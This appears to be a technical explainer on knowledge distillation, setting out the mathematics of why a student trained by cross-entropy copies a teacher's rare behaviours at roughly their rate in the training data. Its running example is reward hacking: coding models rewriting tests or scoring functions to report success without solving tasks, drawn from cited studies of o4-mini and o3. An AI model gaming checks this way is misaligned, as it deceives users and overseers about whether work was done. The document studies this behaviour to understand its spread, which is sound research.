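# Why maximum-likelihood distillation reproduces rare behaviours roughly in proportion to their frequency

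## What does a student model learn from when it imitates another model?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and costs more to run. *KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) dates the technique to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues used large models to generate synthetic training data for small classifiers. In 2015, Hinton and colleagues made it a matter of matching the teacher's output probabilities. Much recent work on language models uses distillation to pass on skills that the teacher acquired late in its training, such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use.

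The teacher's outputs also contain its errors and unwanted behaviours, some of which appear in only one output in a hundred. How often the student reproduces them matters most when they are harmful. For example, a coding model that cheats on its tests once in a hundred attempts may well be used as the teacher for the next one.

### Trajectories and their probabilities

A trajectory is one complete output of a model on a task, including any reasoning and tool calls. For a school mathematics problem, it may be half a page of working and an answer. It can be much longer for a coding agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line and a file editor. *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trajectory as a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, until it gives a final answer. On hard tasks, the paper's student model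 continues this loop for more than ten hours and more than a thousand tool calls.

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is everything the model has in front of it before the next token: the prompt and all that has followed it so far. From the context the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from that distribution. The probability of a whole trajectory y, made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ and written in response to a prompt x, is therefore a product:

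P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

(Tool results enter the context too, but the model does not write them, so they contribute no factor of their own.)

The product of many token probabilities is tiny. A trajectory of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a probability of about 1 in 23,000. But many trajectories can contain the same behaviour, and the probability of the behaviour is the sum of their probabilities. For example, a model can edit a test file at many points in its work and in many different wordings, and all of those trajectories count towards the probability that it edits the tests at all. Nobody can compute that sum directly for a real model, so researchers estimate it by running the model many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs.

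### Sampled text or full probabilities

The simplest way to distil is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects trajectories from the teacher and adjusts the student's weights so that those trajectories become more probable. Taking logarithms turns the product above into a sum, and the loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is the negative of this sum averaged over the N trajectories in the data. Zhang and colleagues use this form:

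loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln Q(token | context), summed over all tokens of all N trajectories

Here Q is the student's probability. A token adds nothing to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the student gives it 0.5, and 4.6 if the student gives it 0.01. Minimising this loss is called maximum likelihood because the aim is to find the weights that make the observed data most probable.

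SFT trains the student on one token per position, the one the teacher sampled. The alternative is to train on the teacher's full token probabilities. Suppose that at some point in a coding task the teacher would open the solution file with probability 0.99 and the test file with probability 0.01. With the full probabilities, the target includes both numbers every time the student trains on that position. With sampled text, the target is the solution file in about 99 trajectories out of 100 and the test file in the other one. The average target is the same, but sampling adds noise, and a small sample may not include the rare choice.

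*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on language models that act through tools, shows how the first method reduces to the second. Its general loss compares the teacher's and student's distributions at every position, often after flattening both so that the teacher's less likely tokens count for more. If only the teacher's text is available, the teacher's distribution at each position is replaced by a probability of 1 on the sampled token and 0 on every other, and the loss becomes the ordinary SFT loss.

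Which method a developer can use depends on their access to the teacher. Training on full probabilities requires a "white-box" teacher, one whose internal numbers the developer can read. The teacher and student must also share a vocabulary, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out, because otherwise their distributions cover different sets of tokens. Companies that sell access to a proprietary model generally return text without the probabilities. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 as examples of such "black-box" teachers and treats SFT on the teacher's responses as the standard way to distill them. *SODA* (2026) calls it the dominant approach.

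### Cross-entropy and the two KL divergences

Three formulas describe how far a student is from its teacher. P(y) is the probability that the teacher produces output y, and Q(y) is the probability that the student does. The sums run over all possible outputs, where an output can be a whole trajectory or a single token.

Cross-entropy is the average of −ln Q(y) over the outputs of the teacher:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(y) ln Q(y)

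The cross-entropy between teacher and student measures how improbable the teacher's outputs are, on average, under the student. The SFT loss estimates it from N samples.

Forward KL (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler) is the average, again over the teacher's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

Forward KL divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the teacher's entropy, −Σ P(y) ln P(y), and is zero only if the teacher's and student's distributions are identical. The teacher's entropy does not depend on the student, so a student that minimises cross-entropy also minimises forward KL. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that minimising forward KL amounts to maximising likelihood on teacher samples.

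Reverse KL swaps the roles, and takes the average over the student's outputs:

KL(Q || P) = Σ Q(y) ln [Q(y) / P(y)]

Forward and reverse KL generally differ. If the teacher gives two continuations probabilities of 0.5 each and the student gives them 0.9 and 0.1, forward KL is 0.51 and reverse KL is 0.37. Forward KL is larger here because it weights the second continuation, which the student underestimates, by the teacher's probability of 0.5 rather than the student's 0.1.

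Forward KL is called mode-covering because it pushes the student to give some probability to everything the teacher does. The ratio P/Q grows without limit as the student's probability for any of the teacher's outputs approaches zero. Reverse KL is called mode-seeking because it tends to concentrate the student on part of what the teacher does, since outputs that the student never produces add nothing to the sum.

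In practice, the available data limits the choice between forward and reverse KL. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove that forward KL between whole trajectories splits exactly into token-by-token forward KLs, with contexts taken from the teacher's trajectories. A fixed file of teacher outputs supplies those contexts. Reverse KL requires contexts from the student's own trajectories, along with the teacher's probability for what the student wrote. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that SFT is forward KL estimated from samples, and that samples alone are not enough for reverse KL. Developers who want reverse KL typically use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the outputs and the teacher scores each token.

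### A hack that passes the tests

Many tasks on which teachers produce trajectories have an automatic check. The proxy reward is the result of that check, and the true reward is whether the model did the task. Reward hacking means passing the check without doing the task.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which both the proxy reward and the true reward are easy to compute. The model has to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number exactly once. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, a correct answer is 3 × 5 + 7. The model gets two Python files, one containing the problem with a blank for the expression and the other containing the test that checks the answer. An honest model fills in the blank, but a model can also hack the task by rewriting the test to return "True" for any expression,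 which gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

The teacher in this study was o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It occasionally cheated when it failed to find a correct solution, although Khalifa and colleagues did not set out to collect hacks. They collected about 16,000 trajectories and, following common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

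Hacks of this kind also occur outside toy environments. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes runs in which OpenAI's o3 replaced the scoring function of a programming contest with one that always returned a perfect score. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs across one of its task suites and warned that it may have missed some. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

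### How hacks get into the data unnoticed

Developers usually run the teacher on many tasks and train the student only on the trajectories that succeed, which is called rejection sampling. *SWE-smith* (2025) did this with strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet as teachers and smaller Qwen models as students. *SWE-Prime* (2026), which selects useful segments within coding trajectories, uses plain rejection sampling as its baseline, with SFT on all 32,161 trajectories that resolved their task. Zhang and colleagues, whose teacher was Kimi K3, keep only trajectories that pass every unit test, and write that this "ensures that the retained trajectories are correct".

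The filter removes wrong solutions only if the tests can detect them. A successful hack passes the tests by definition, so the filter keeps it. The filter also removes honest failures, which raises the share of hacks in the remaining data. Suppose a teacher makes 10,000 attempts, hacks successfully in 100 of them and honestly solves half of the other 9,900. The filter then keeps 5,050 trajectories, and hacks rise from 1% of the attempts to about 2% of the data. The contaminated share, p, therefore refers to the trajectories the student trains on, not to the teacher's raw attempts. Likewise, the distribution P that the student imitates is the teacher's distribution after filtering.

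Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often patches that pass their tests are still wrong. He ran 873 submitted patches from passing trajectories in the public SWE-smith data alongside the reference solution. On inputs mentioned in the task description, 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the reference. Many of these differences were harmless, such as changes in ordering or formatting, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. In two other public training sets, the corresponding figures were 5.4% and 2.3%.

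These rates measure wrong fixes, not test-editing specifically. Some of the wrong fixes are hacks, such as a patch that special-cases the exact path the test checks, while others are incomplete repairs that the tests missed. Models made all the final judgements, and no person labelled any of the cases. A second reviewing model, which did not see the first one's verdicts, agreed on most of the wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data but added 32 more. Even so, the audit suggests that a contaminated share of around 1% is quite ordinary for data that has passed its tests.

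METR searched for hacks both by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. When it compared the two methods on one set of runs, each missed hacks that the other found.

### One hundred hacks in ten thousand

Suppose a developer has 10,000 teacher trajectories on coding tasks, all of which passed their tests. The teacher solved the task in 9,900 of them and edited the tests in the other 100, so the contaminated share is p = 100/10,000 = 0.01. The hacks are scattered randomly across the tasks, and the developer does not know they are there. The developer trains a student on all 10,000 trajectories by SFT, then gives it new tasks of the same kind. The student's rate, q, is the probability that it edits the tests on such a task.

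Minimising cross-entropy should bring q close to 1%, the share of training trajectories that edit the tests, so 10,000 attempts by the student would include about 100 that edit them. For every trajectory that edits the tests, the student trains on 99 that do not, and each of these makes honest work more probable, but together they don't push q to zero. A classifier trained on data where one label in a hundred is wrong at random can still pick the right class nearly every time, because it picks only the most probable class. The student instead samples from the distribution it has learned, so it sometimes produces the rare behaviour too.

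## Why does the loss push the student towards the frequency in the data?

In the example of 100 hacks among 10,000 trajectories, a student that always worked honestly would agree with its data 99 times out of 100. Its loss would still be infinite, because it would give the 100 hacks a probability of zero.

### The minimum of the loss

Minimising cross-entropy means minimising forward KL, which is never negative. This follows from the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = Q(y)/P(y) and summing over everything the teacher can produce gives:

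−KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) ln [Q(y)/P(y)] ≤ Σ P(y) [Q(y)/P(y) − 1] = Σ Q(y) − Σ P(y) ≤ 0

The last step holds because the teacher's probabilities sum to 1 and the student's sum to at most 1. Forward KL is zero only if Q(y) = P(y) for every output y, so the best possible student has the same distribution as the teacher, including its rate of hacking.

In SFT, P is the distribution of the training file, where each of the 10,000 trajectories has probability 1/10,000. The loss is therefore lowest for a student that outputs a random training trajectory. It would hack in exactly 1% of its outputs, but it would be useless on new tasks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) mention such a model in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and point out that it fails to estimate the distribution behind the examples, which is the actual aim. Real students stop well short of this minimum, so the argument has to hold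 for a student that is still wrong about many other things.

### Separating the hacks from the honest work

Sort all possible trajectories into two groups: those that edit the tests and those that don't. The teacher's probability of producing one particular hack y is p × P(y | hack), the probability that it hacks at all times the probability that it hacks in exactly this way. The student's probability is q × Q(y | hack). The logarithm of the ratio then splits in two:

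ln [P(y)/Q(y)] = ln (p/q) + ln [P(y | hack)/Q(y | hack)]

The honest trajectories split in the same way, with 1 − p and 1 − q in place of p and q. Averaging over all of the teacher's trajectories gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(P || Q) = kl(p || q) + p × KL(within hacks) + (1 − p) × KL(within honest work)

kl(p || q) = p ln (p/q) + (1 − p) ln [(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The term kl(p || q) depends only on the two rates. KL(within hacks) measures how much the student's hacks differ from the teacher's, for example in which line of the test file they change and how they word the edit. Its weight is only 0.01, so reproducing these details badly adds little to the loss. KL(within honest work) covers everything else the student has to learn and has a weight of 0.99.

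None of the terms can be negative, so a student cannot make up for a wrong rate by doing better on the other terms. The split also works for any behaviour that divides the trajectories into two groups, even one that nobody considered when collecting the data.

### How the pushes balance

A softmax model adjusts its probabilities by changing its logits, the scores it converts into probabilities. Log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), are therefore a natural scale for tracking the student's rate, q. On this scale, 50% is 0, 1% is −4.6 and one in a million is −13.8.

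Suppose that the student can change the log-odds of hacking and leave the distributions within the two groups as they are. Only kl(p || q) then changes. Its derivative with respect to q is

−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p)/[q(1 − q)]

A small change in the log-odds changes q by q(1 − q) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the slope of the loss in the log-odds:

slope = q − p

If the student hacks at a higher rate than the rate in the data, the slope is positive and gradient descent lowers the log-odds of hacking. If its rate is lower, the slope is negative and gradient descent raises them. The slope is zero only when the two rates are equal (q = p).

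Each hack in the data pushes the student's log-odds of hacking up by 1 − q, where q is the student's current probability of hacking, and each honest trajectory pushes them down by q. Suppose one trajectory in 100 is a hack. If the student currently hacks 5% of the time, the hack pushes up by 0.95 and the 99 honest trajectories together push down by 4.95. If it hacks 0.1% of the time, the hack pushes up by 0.999 and the honest trajectories together push down by only 0.099. At 1%, both pushes equal 0.99. The honest trajectories cannot push the hack rate to zero because each one pushes less as the hack becomes rarer.

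Training uses small batches, so the balance holds only on average. With 64 trajectories in a batch, about half of the batches contain no hack and push the student's hack rate down. The other half push it back up more strongly.

Kalai and colleagues do the same calculation in a slightly different form. They multiply a model's probabilities for some set of outputs by a factor s, rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1, and ask how the loss changes as s moves away from 1. The size of the slope is the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the set. Their set contains the outputs that the model gives more than a certain probability, but the algebra is the same for any set, including the set of all hacks. Multiplying by s adds ln s to the log-odds, so the slope is again q − p. Kalai and colleagues conclude that any class of models able to approximate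 such a rescaling should end up with a small difference between the two probabilities. They also note that base models may replicate errors in their training text, which they call "garbage in, garbage out" and consider too obvious to need a formal treatment.

### What a wrong rate costs

The table gives kl(p || q) in nats for p = 0.01. A loss is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms.

| Student's rate q | Extra loss per trajectory (nats) | Slope q − p |
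|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0031 | +0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.0019 | −0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| 0.000001 | 0.082 | −0.010 |
| 0 | infinite | −0.010 (limit) |

All but the last of these increases in loss are tiny. Even a very predictable trajectory of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a loss of about 10 nats. A student that hacks at a tenth of the frequency in the data adds 0.014 nats to that, or roughly one part in 700. Coding trajectories are often much longer and less predictable, which makes the fraction even smaller.

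A low total loss therefore doesn't prove that the rates match. If the forward KL over whole trajectories were below 0.0019 nats, the student's rate would have to lie between 0.5% and about 1.75%, because kl(p || q) cannot exceed the total KL. But a discrepancy of only 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, while a student that hacked only once in a million attempts would add just 0.082 nats. The developer also usually doesn't know the teacher's entropy, so they can't tell how much of the loss is KL.

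The slope of the loss is a better guide than its size to how training will change q, the student's probability of producing the hack. Other tokens add to the loss, but they don't affect its slope with respect to the hack's log-odds as long as the student can adjust those log-odds separately. Even if matching p, the hack's frequency in the data, would reduce the loss only slightly, gradient descent keeps moving q towards p until q reaches it or training ends.

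### Where the choice sits in the token sequence

SFT only adjusts the probability of the next token, given the context. It never computes q, and it has no label for hacks. The student can still match the rate of a behaviour that may take hundreds of tokens, because a few of those tokens largely determine whether the behaviour occurs.

In the earlier example, when the teacher names the file it will open, it picks the test file with probability 0.01 and the solution file otherwise. That choice is the only unlikely step. Once the context contains the command that opens the test file, the teacher is almost certain to find the assertion, replace it with a line that always succeeds, run the tests and report success. If each of the next 50 tokens has a probability of 0.999, the whole continuation has a probability of about 0.95.

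If the student has the correct rate, its loss on that choice is 4.6 nats in a trajectory that hacks and 0.01 in one that doesn't, for an average of 0.056. No student can get a lower average, because the teacher's choice is random. If the student gives the test file a probability of one in a million, the loss in a hacking trajectory rises to 13.8 nats and the average to 0.138. The difference between the two averages is the 0.082 in the table.

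Honest trajectories and hacks give different next tokens for the same context only at the branching token. No honest trajectory contains a half-finished edit to the test file, so after that token the 100 hacks are the only direct evidence of what comes next, and they all continue the same way. A student can therefore learn to complete the hack quite reliably once it has begun, while beginning it only once in a hundred attempts.

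A teacher may also have several chances to hack in one trajectory. If it has 20 chances and hacks with a probability of 0.05% at each, it hacks in just under 1% of its trajectories. A student that matches the teacher's probability at each chance also matches this overall rate.

Distillation on full probabilities has the same balance at each token. Hinton and colleagues' *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) derives the slope of the loss for each of the student's logits. At a temperature of 1, this slope is the student's probability for that token minus the teacher's. Temperature is the number by which the logits are divided before the softmax, and a high one flattens the distribution. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.01, the slope that raises the student's logit is at most 0.01 in size. For a token with a probability of one in a million, that limit is 10,000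 times smaller. At very high temperatures, the loss becomes equivalent to half the squared difference between the two models' logits, and rare tokens count as much as common ones. In both cases, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

### When imitation averages behaviours instead

Some imitation learners blend the behaviours in their training data. For example, a robot might learn to pass an obstacle from demonstrations labelled −1 for passing on the left and +1 for passing on the right. If half of the demonstrations go each way and the robot learns to predict one number by minimising squared error, its best prediction is the mean, 0, which takes it straight into the obstacle. If only 1% go right, the mean is −0.98, so the robot always passes on the left, slightly closer to the obstacle than in the demonstrations.

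Maximum likelihood doesn't prevent this if the model can represent only a single peak. A Gaussian fitted to the same 99:1 mixture has a mean of −0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The rare action is then about ten standard deviations from the mean, so the robot would almost never go right. For the even split, the fitted Gaussian has its highest density at 0, where there are no demonstrations.

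*MIRROR* (Bhaskar, Tokekar and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in robot learning, where squared error can average distinct behaviours into poor actions. It lists earlier remedies, including models that choose from discrete actions and models that mix several distributions. Its own objective requires at least one of several generated action sequences to lie close to each demonstration. In a simulated manipulation benchmark, the same network succeeded 48.4% of the time with squared error and 67.9% with the new objective. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, since an intermediate version of the objective that also avoids squared error reached only 54.6%.

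A language model chooses a discrete token at every step. The name of the test file and the name of the solution file have separate logits, with no token halfway between them, so the softmax can give one a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. The chosen name then becomes part of the context, so later tokens can differ completely depending on which was chosen. Zucchet and Linderman therefore call the usual textbook picture, a single Gaussian fitted to a mixture of Gaussians, an imperfect proxy for language models.

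### What calibration theory adds

The slope argument is part of a larger body of work on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. The probability that the student gives to hacking on a task is a similar forecast. A student that gives hacking a 1% probability on each of a large group of tasks is calibrated if about 1% of the teacher's trajectories on those tasks are hacks.

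A loss is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only when the prediction equals the true probability, as with cross-entropy. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for yes-or-no predictions under such a loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs can lower its expected loss. For example, if it rains on only 20% of the days with a forecast of 30%, replacing 30% with 20% on those days lowers the loss. If the forecasts already match the frequencies, no replacement lowers it.

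The predictor doesn't have to be close to the best possible one. It can lack most of the information that would improve its forecasts, as long as it can't reduce the loss further just by adjusting the probabilities it predicts. A student is in this position when it still has much to learn about coding but no easy correction to its rate of hacking would lower the loss.

Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for predictors that are only nearly calibrated. For cross-entropy, they allow adjustments that shift the log-odds by at most 4 and vary gradually with the prediction. Let g be the largest reduction in loss that such an adjustment can achieve, and e their measure of calibration error. Then:

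2e² ≤ g ≤ 4e

If the student gives the same q to every task, e is the distance between q and p. For a behaviour at 1%, the guarantee is rather loose. To rule out a student that practically never hacks, the error must be below 0.01, which the theorem guarantees only if g is below 0.0002 nats. The exact loss formula is more informative about a single rare behaviour, but the theorem also covers students whose rate varies from task to task.

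Minimising a proper loss doesn't always produce a calibrated model. In one example, two classes are equally common, and a single number x is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for the first class and between −1 and 3 for the second. The true probability of the second class is 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, so it gives wrong probabilities at almost every x. It still gets the overall frequency right because it has a constant term, which shifts all the log-odds equally. The slope of the loss with respect to that term is the average prediction minus the actual frequency, and this slope is zero when the loss is minimised. Matching an overall rate therefore requires much less of a model than matching the rate in every kind of situation.

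In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) apply calibration to the content of a language model's output. They argue that calibrated token probabilities mean little by themselves, because old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated in this sense and mostly produced gibberish. Under their definition, a model is calibrated if the facts or falsehoods it generates with a given probability have an average frequency in natural text equal to that probability.

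Kalai and Vempala then consider arbitrary facts, such as what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict. They prove that a calibrated model's rate of false statements of this kind has a lower bound close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If half of them appear only once, the model should make up about half of its statements about lunches, even if every statement in its training data was true. A model can go well below this bound only if it is miscalibrated.

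Hacks are a simpler case because they are already in the data and the student doesn't have to invent them, but a similar conclusion holds. If a student never hacks after training on data with 1% hacks, the total probability it gives to hacks is one percentage point too low, and cross-entropy training pushes against that error.

Kalai and Vempala's definition doesn't determine the rate of hacking by itself, because a model that gives every possible output the same probability also satisfies it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, let the researcher choose how to group outputs. A function B assigns each output to a class, such as all answers that mean "Paris", and the model's probability for a class is the sum over the outputs in it. They prove that a model is calibrated with respect to the most probable class exactly when its loss can't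 be lowered by raising or lowering the probability of everything in that class together, by an amount that depends on how probable the class already is. If the two classes are hacks and honest work, and honest work is always more probable, this result extends the slope argument to tasks with different rates of hacking.

### Changing a rate one token at a time

The proofs treat the probability of a group as something that the model can adjust directly, but a language model can only adjust next-token probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues work out what it needs for this. Suppose that the student should multiply the odds of hacking by s. For each candidate next token, let h be the probability that the trajectory will end up as a hack if the student writes that token. The new next-token probabilities are then proportional to

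old probability × [1 + (s − 1) × h]

This is easy at the branching token. In the simplest case, h is 1 for the test file and 0 for the solution file, so the student multiplies the probability of the test file by s and rescales. Earlier in the trajectory, h is often nearly the same for every candidate token, so the factor in brackets cancels and the student doesn't have to change anything there. Behaviours that build up gradually are harder, because many tokens each shift h a little and the student has to estimate each shift.

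Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture from this that a model trained with cross-entropy will be calibrated for a set of classes if it can easily learn to predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed among them. In over 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, nearly all models without post-training were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. When these models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they were poorly calibrated and gave too little probability to their most common answer. On school-level problems, that answer was almost always correct but often had only a weak plurality.

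These experiments compare a model's answers with the correct answers rather than a teacher's outputs, so they don't directly measure how often a student repeats a rare behaviour. But they suggest that proportional copying is safest to expect when a behaviour begins with a recognisable choice, such as opening the test file. When a program drifts over hundreds of lines towards handling only the tested cases, there is no single point at which the student can correct how often it does this.

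### Conditions for the result

The derivation assumes that the student can change the log-odds of the hack without affecting its other predictions. If the same weights also control many other predictions, correcting the rate of hacking may make those predictions worse, and training will stop at a compromise. Zucchet and Linderman show this with a toy student that computes next-token probabilities from a random vector for each context and one shared weight matrix. The student reproduces the teacher almost exactly when there are few contexts, but can't when there are too many. In that case, minimising forward KL gives the student more entropy than the teacher on average, but this doesn't determine the rate of any particular behaviour.

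The student matches the frequency in the data only if training has also converged. The slope q − p is at most 0.01 in size when the student starts below the 1% target, but it can approach 0.99 when the student starts above it. In plain gradient descent on the log-odds alone, a student that starts at one in a million takes about 13 times as long to come within a factor of two of 1% as one that starts at 50%. Practical optimisers rescale their steps, so this ratio is only a rough guide, but a behaviour that starts out very unlikely can still be well below its frequency in the data when training stops.

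Converging on the training data isn't quite enough for calibration on new tasks either. Such calibration requires that no simple adjustment would lower the loss on new data, and Błasiok and colleagues stress that training only ensures this for the data it uses. They attribute the poor calibration of an earlier generation of image classifiers to the gap between the training loss and the loss on new data, as those models fitted small datasets perfectly. Large language models usually see most of their pretraining text about once, which keeps the two losses close. SFT on a few thousand trajectories, repeated several times, is more like how those classifiers were trained.

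The token-by-token loss compares student and teacher on prefixes of trajectories that the teacher wrote, but when the student works alone, it continues from prefixes it wrote itself. This would make no difference if the student matched every next-token probability exactly, because the product of those probabilities would be the teacher's distribution over whole trajectories. An imperfect student, however, can reach situations that the teacher rarely met. For example, if the teacher hacks mainly after failing to find a solution and the student fails more often, the student can hack too often overall even if it hacks with the same probability as the teacher in each situation.

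Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a guarantee that does apply while the imitator is acting, but for a very different learner. This learner keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose. An event that is sufficiently unlikely when the demonstrator acts stays unlikely when the imitator acts, provided the true demonstrator is among the plausible models.

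The theorem doesn't cover SFT, which has neither this caution nor a demonstrator to ask. The bound is also very weak, because it tightens only with a power of the logarithm of the event's rarity. For something the demonstrator does 1% of the time, its upper limit on the imitator's probability is above 1, so it rules nothing out.

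## How closely do trained models match the frequency?

A real language model may not meet the conditions under which the student's rate, q, matches the contaminated share, p. Researchers have tested parts of the prediction, mostly on things other than hacking.

### Average uncertainty and the training loss

Zucchet and Linderman prove that minimising cross-entropy makes the student's entropy equal its loss, on average over the training data, once training has converged. The entropy at a position is the average of −ln Q over the tokens that the student itself would write, so it measures how uncertain the student is. The loss is the same average over the tokens in the data. This equality is easy to check on public models.

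The proof resembles the earlier slope argument. Multiply all the student's logits by 1 + ε, which a language model can do by rescaling its last weight matrix. A small positive ε makes the student more confident everywhere. At ε = 0, the slope of the loss at one position is

slope = (student's average logit) − (average logit of the tokens in the data)

A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared by all tokens at that position. The slope therefore also equals the loss minus the student's entropy. At a stationary point of training, the slope averages zero over the training data, so the average loss equals the student's average entropy.

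This holds even if the student imitates its teacher badly. The loss is the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL, so a poor student is too uncertain on average, with entropy exceeding the teacher's by exactly the remaining KL.

Developers usually stop pretraining before it has fully converged, so the identity could easily fail in practice. Zucchet and Linderman tested it on OLMo 2, a family of open models with public training data, at four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and on eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. At the end of pretraining, entropy and loss agreed closely in both families. The larger models had lower loss and correspondingly lower entropy. After SFT, the OLMo 2 models also satisfied the identity on the fine-tuning data.

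After SFT, their entropy no longer matched their loss on the pretraining data. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a fine-tuned model is no longer at a stationary point for the older data. Fine-tuning may therefore change a rate that a model learned in pretraining, so the best comparison for a student's rate is the rate in the data it trained on last. The two averages also matched on the fine-tuning data before the models had trained on it, which the theorem doesn't guarantee either, so a match is weak evidence that a model has learned a particular dataset.

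It is even weaker evidence about a single behaviour. For a choice between two tokens, the loss minus the entropy is

(q − p) × ln[q/(1 − q)]

If the teacher opens the test file with probability 0.01 and the student with probability 0.001, this difference is +0.062 nats. Suppose that at another, equally common choice, the teacher gives a token probability 0.9 and the student gives it 0.867. The difference there is −0.062 nats. The two differences cancel, so the identity holds even though the student hacks at a tenth of the teacher's rate.

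Even without such cancellation, the effect would be hard to see, because a wrong hack rate barely changes either average. Training also corrects a model's general confidence much faster than its hack rate, because every token in the data helps correct the confidence and very few help correct the hack rate.

### Students of a known teacher

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, compared students with their teacher sentence by sentence. They trained a GPT-2 teacher on 1.5 million sentences from the web and sampled a million new sentences from it. They then trained the students on these samples. The students were GPT-2 models of several sizes and an LSTM, an older type of network. One student had the same size and architecture as the teacher, so it could in principle have copied the teacher exactly.

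On 500,000 fresh sentences from the teacher, the students' probabilities were mostly too low, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. But on the training sentences, the same-sized student's error had fallen almost to zero by about the fifth pass through the data, for common and rare sentences alike.

Some shortfall on fresh sentences is unavoidable, because forward KL is positive for every imperfect student. More informatively, the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. LeBrun and colleagues found that the students gave too much probability to garbled versions of the sentences. This fits Zucchet and Linderman's conclusion that pretrained models tend to assign some probability to text that the data would never contain. More training data reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it, and teachers with lower entropy made it worse.

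A student can underestimate the probability of rare sentences without getting the frequency of a rare behaviour wrong, though. For example, it can give too little probability to every hack in the teacher's exact words and still hack 1% of the time in slightly different words. In the chain rule from the previous section, such errors add to KL(within hacks) and leave kl(p || q) at zero. The rate falls only if the lost probability goes to trajectories that no longer edit the tests, for example when the student garbles the command that opens the file.

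### Training models to sample at a stated frequency

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) used a task with exactly known correct frequencies. Their prompts ask for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and standard deviation. They took 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families, and fine-tuned each model in two ways.

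The first way was ordinary SFT on sampled answers, with 32 numbers drawn from the requested distribution for each of 1,988 prompts. The second way used the full probabilities. At each token, Baldelli and colleagues computed the next-token distribution from the probabilities of all the numbers that could still follow, and trained the model on it with forward KL. If 30% of the probability belongs to numbers whose first token is "4", the target for that token is 0.3.

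They tested the models on 12 kinds of distribution absent from training and on new parameter values for the 24 kinds included in it. For each test prompt, they drew 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1. To measure the error, they sorted the answers, compared each with the value expected at that rank in the target distribution, and averaged the gaps. They then divided this average, called the Wasserstein distance, by the width of the target distribution.

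With both kinds of training, the distance fell by a median factor of two to four. The forward KL between the target's next-token probabilities and the model's fell about tenfold. After training, the models' frequencies were therefore much closer to the target, but still not exact. The distances measured before training are somewhat unreliable, because a few absurd answers can dominate them. One answer of around 10³¹ from the original GPT-OSS-20B produced an error of about 10²⁸ on that prompt. Taking the median across distributions removes most, but not all, of these distortions.

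Training on sampled answers worked about as well as training on full probabilities, with no statistically significant difference when Baldelli and colleagues gave both methods the same number of training steps. This supports the earlier argument that sampling only adds noise, although the noise was considerable here. With 32 draws per prompt, an outcome with a probability of 1% never appears for nearly three quarters of the prompts. A model can learn the frequency of such an outcome only by combining evidence from many prompts, as the student in the running example must do with 100 hacks spread across 10,000 tasks.

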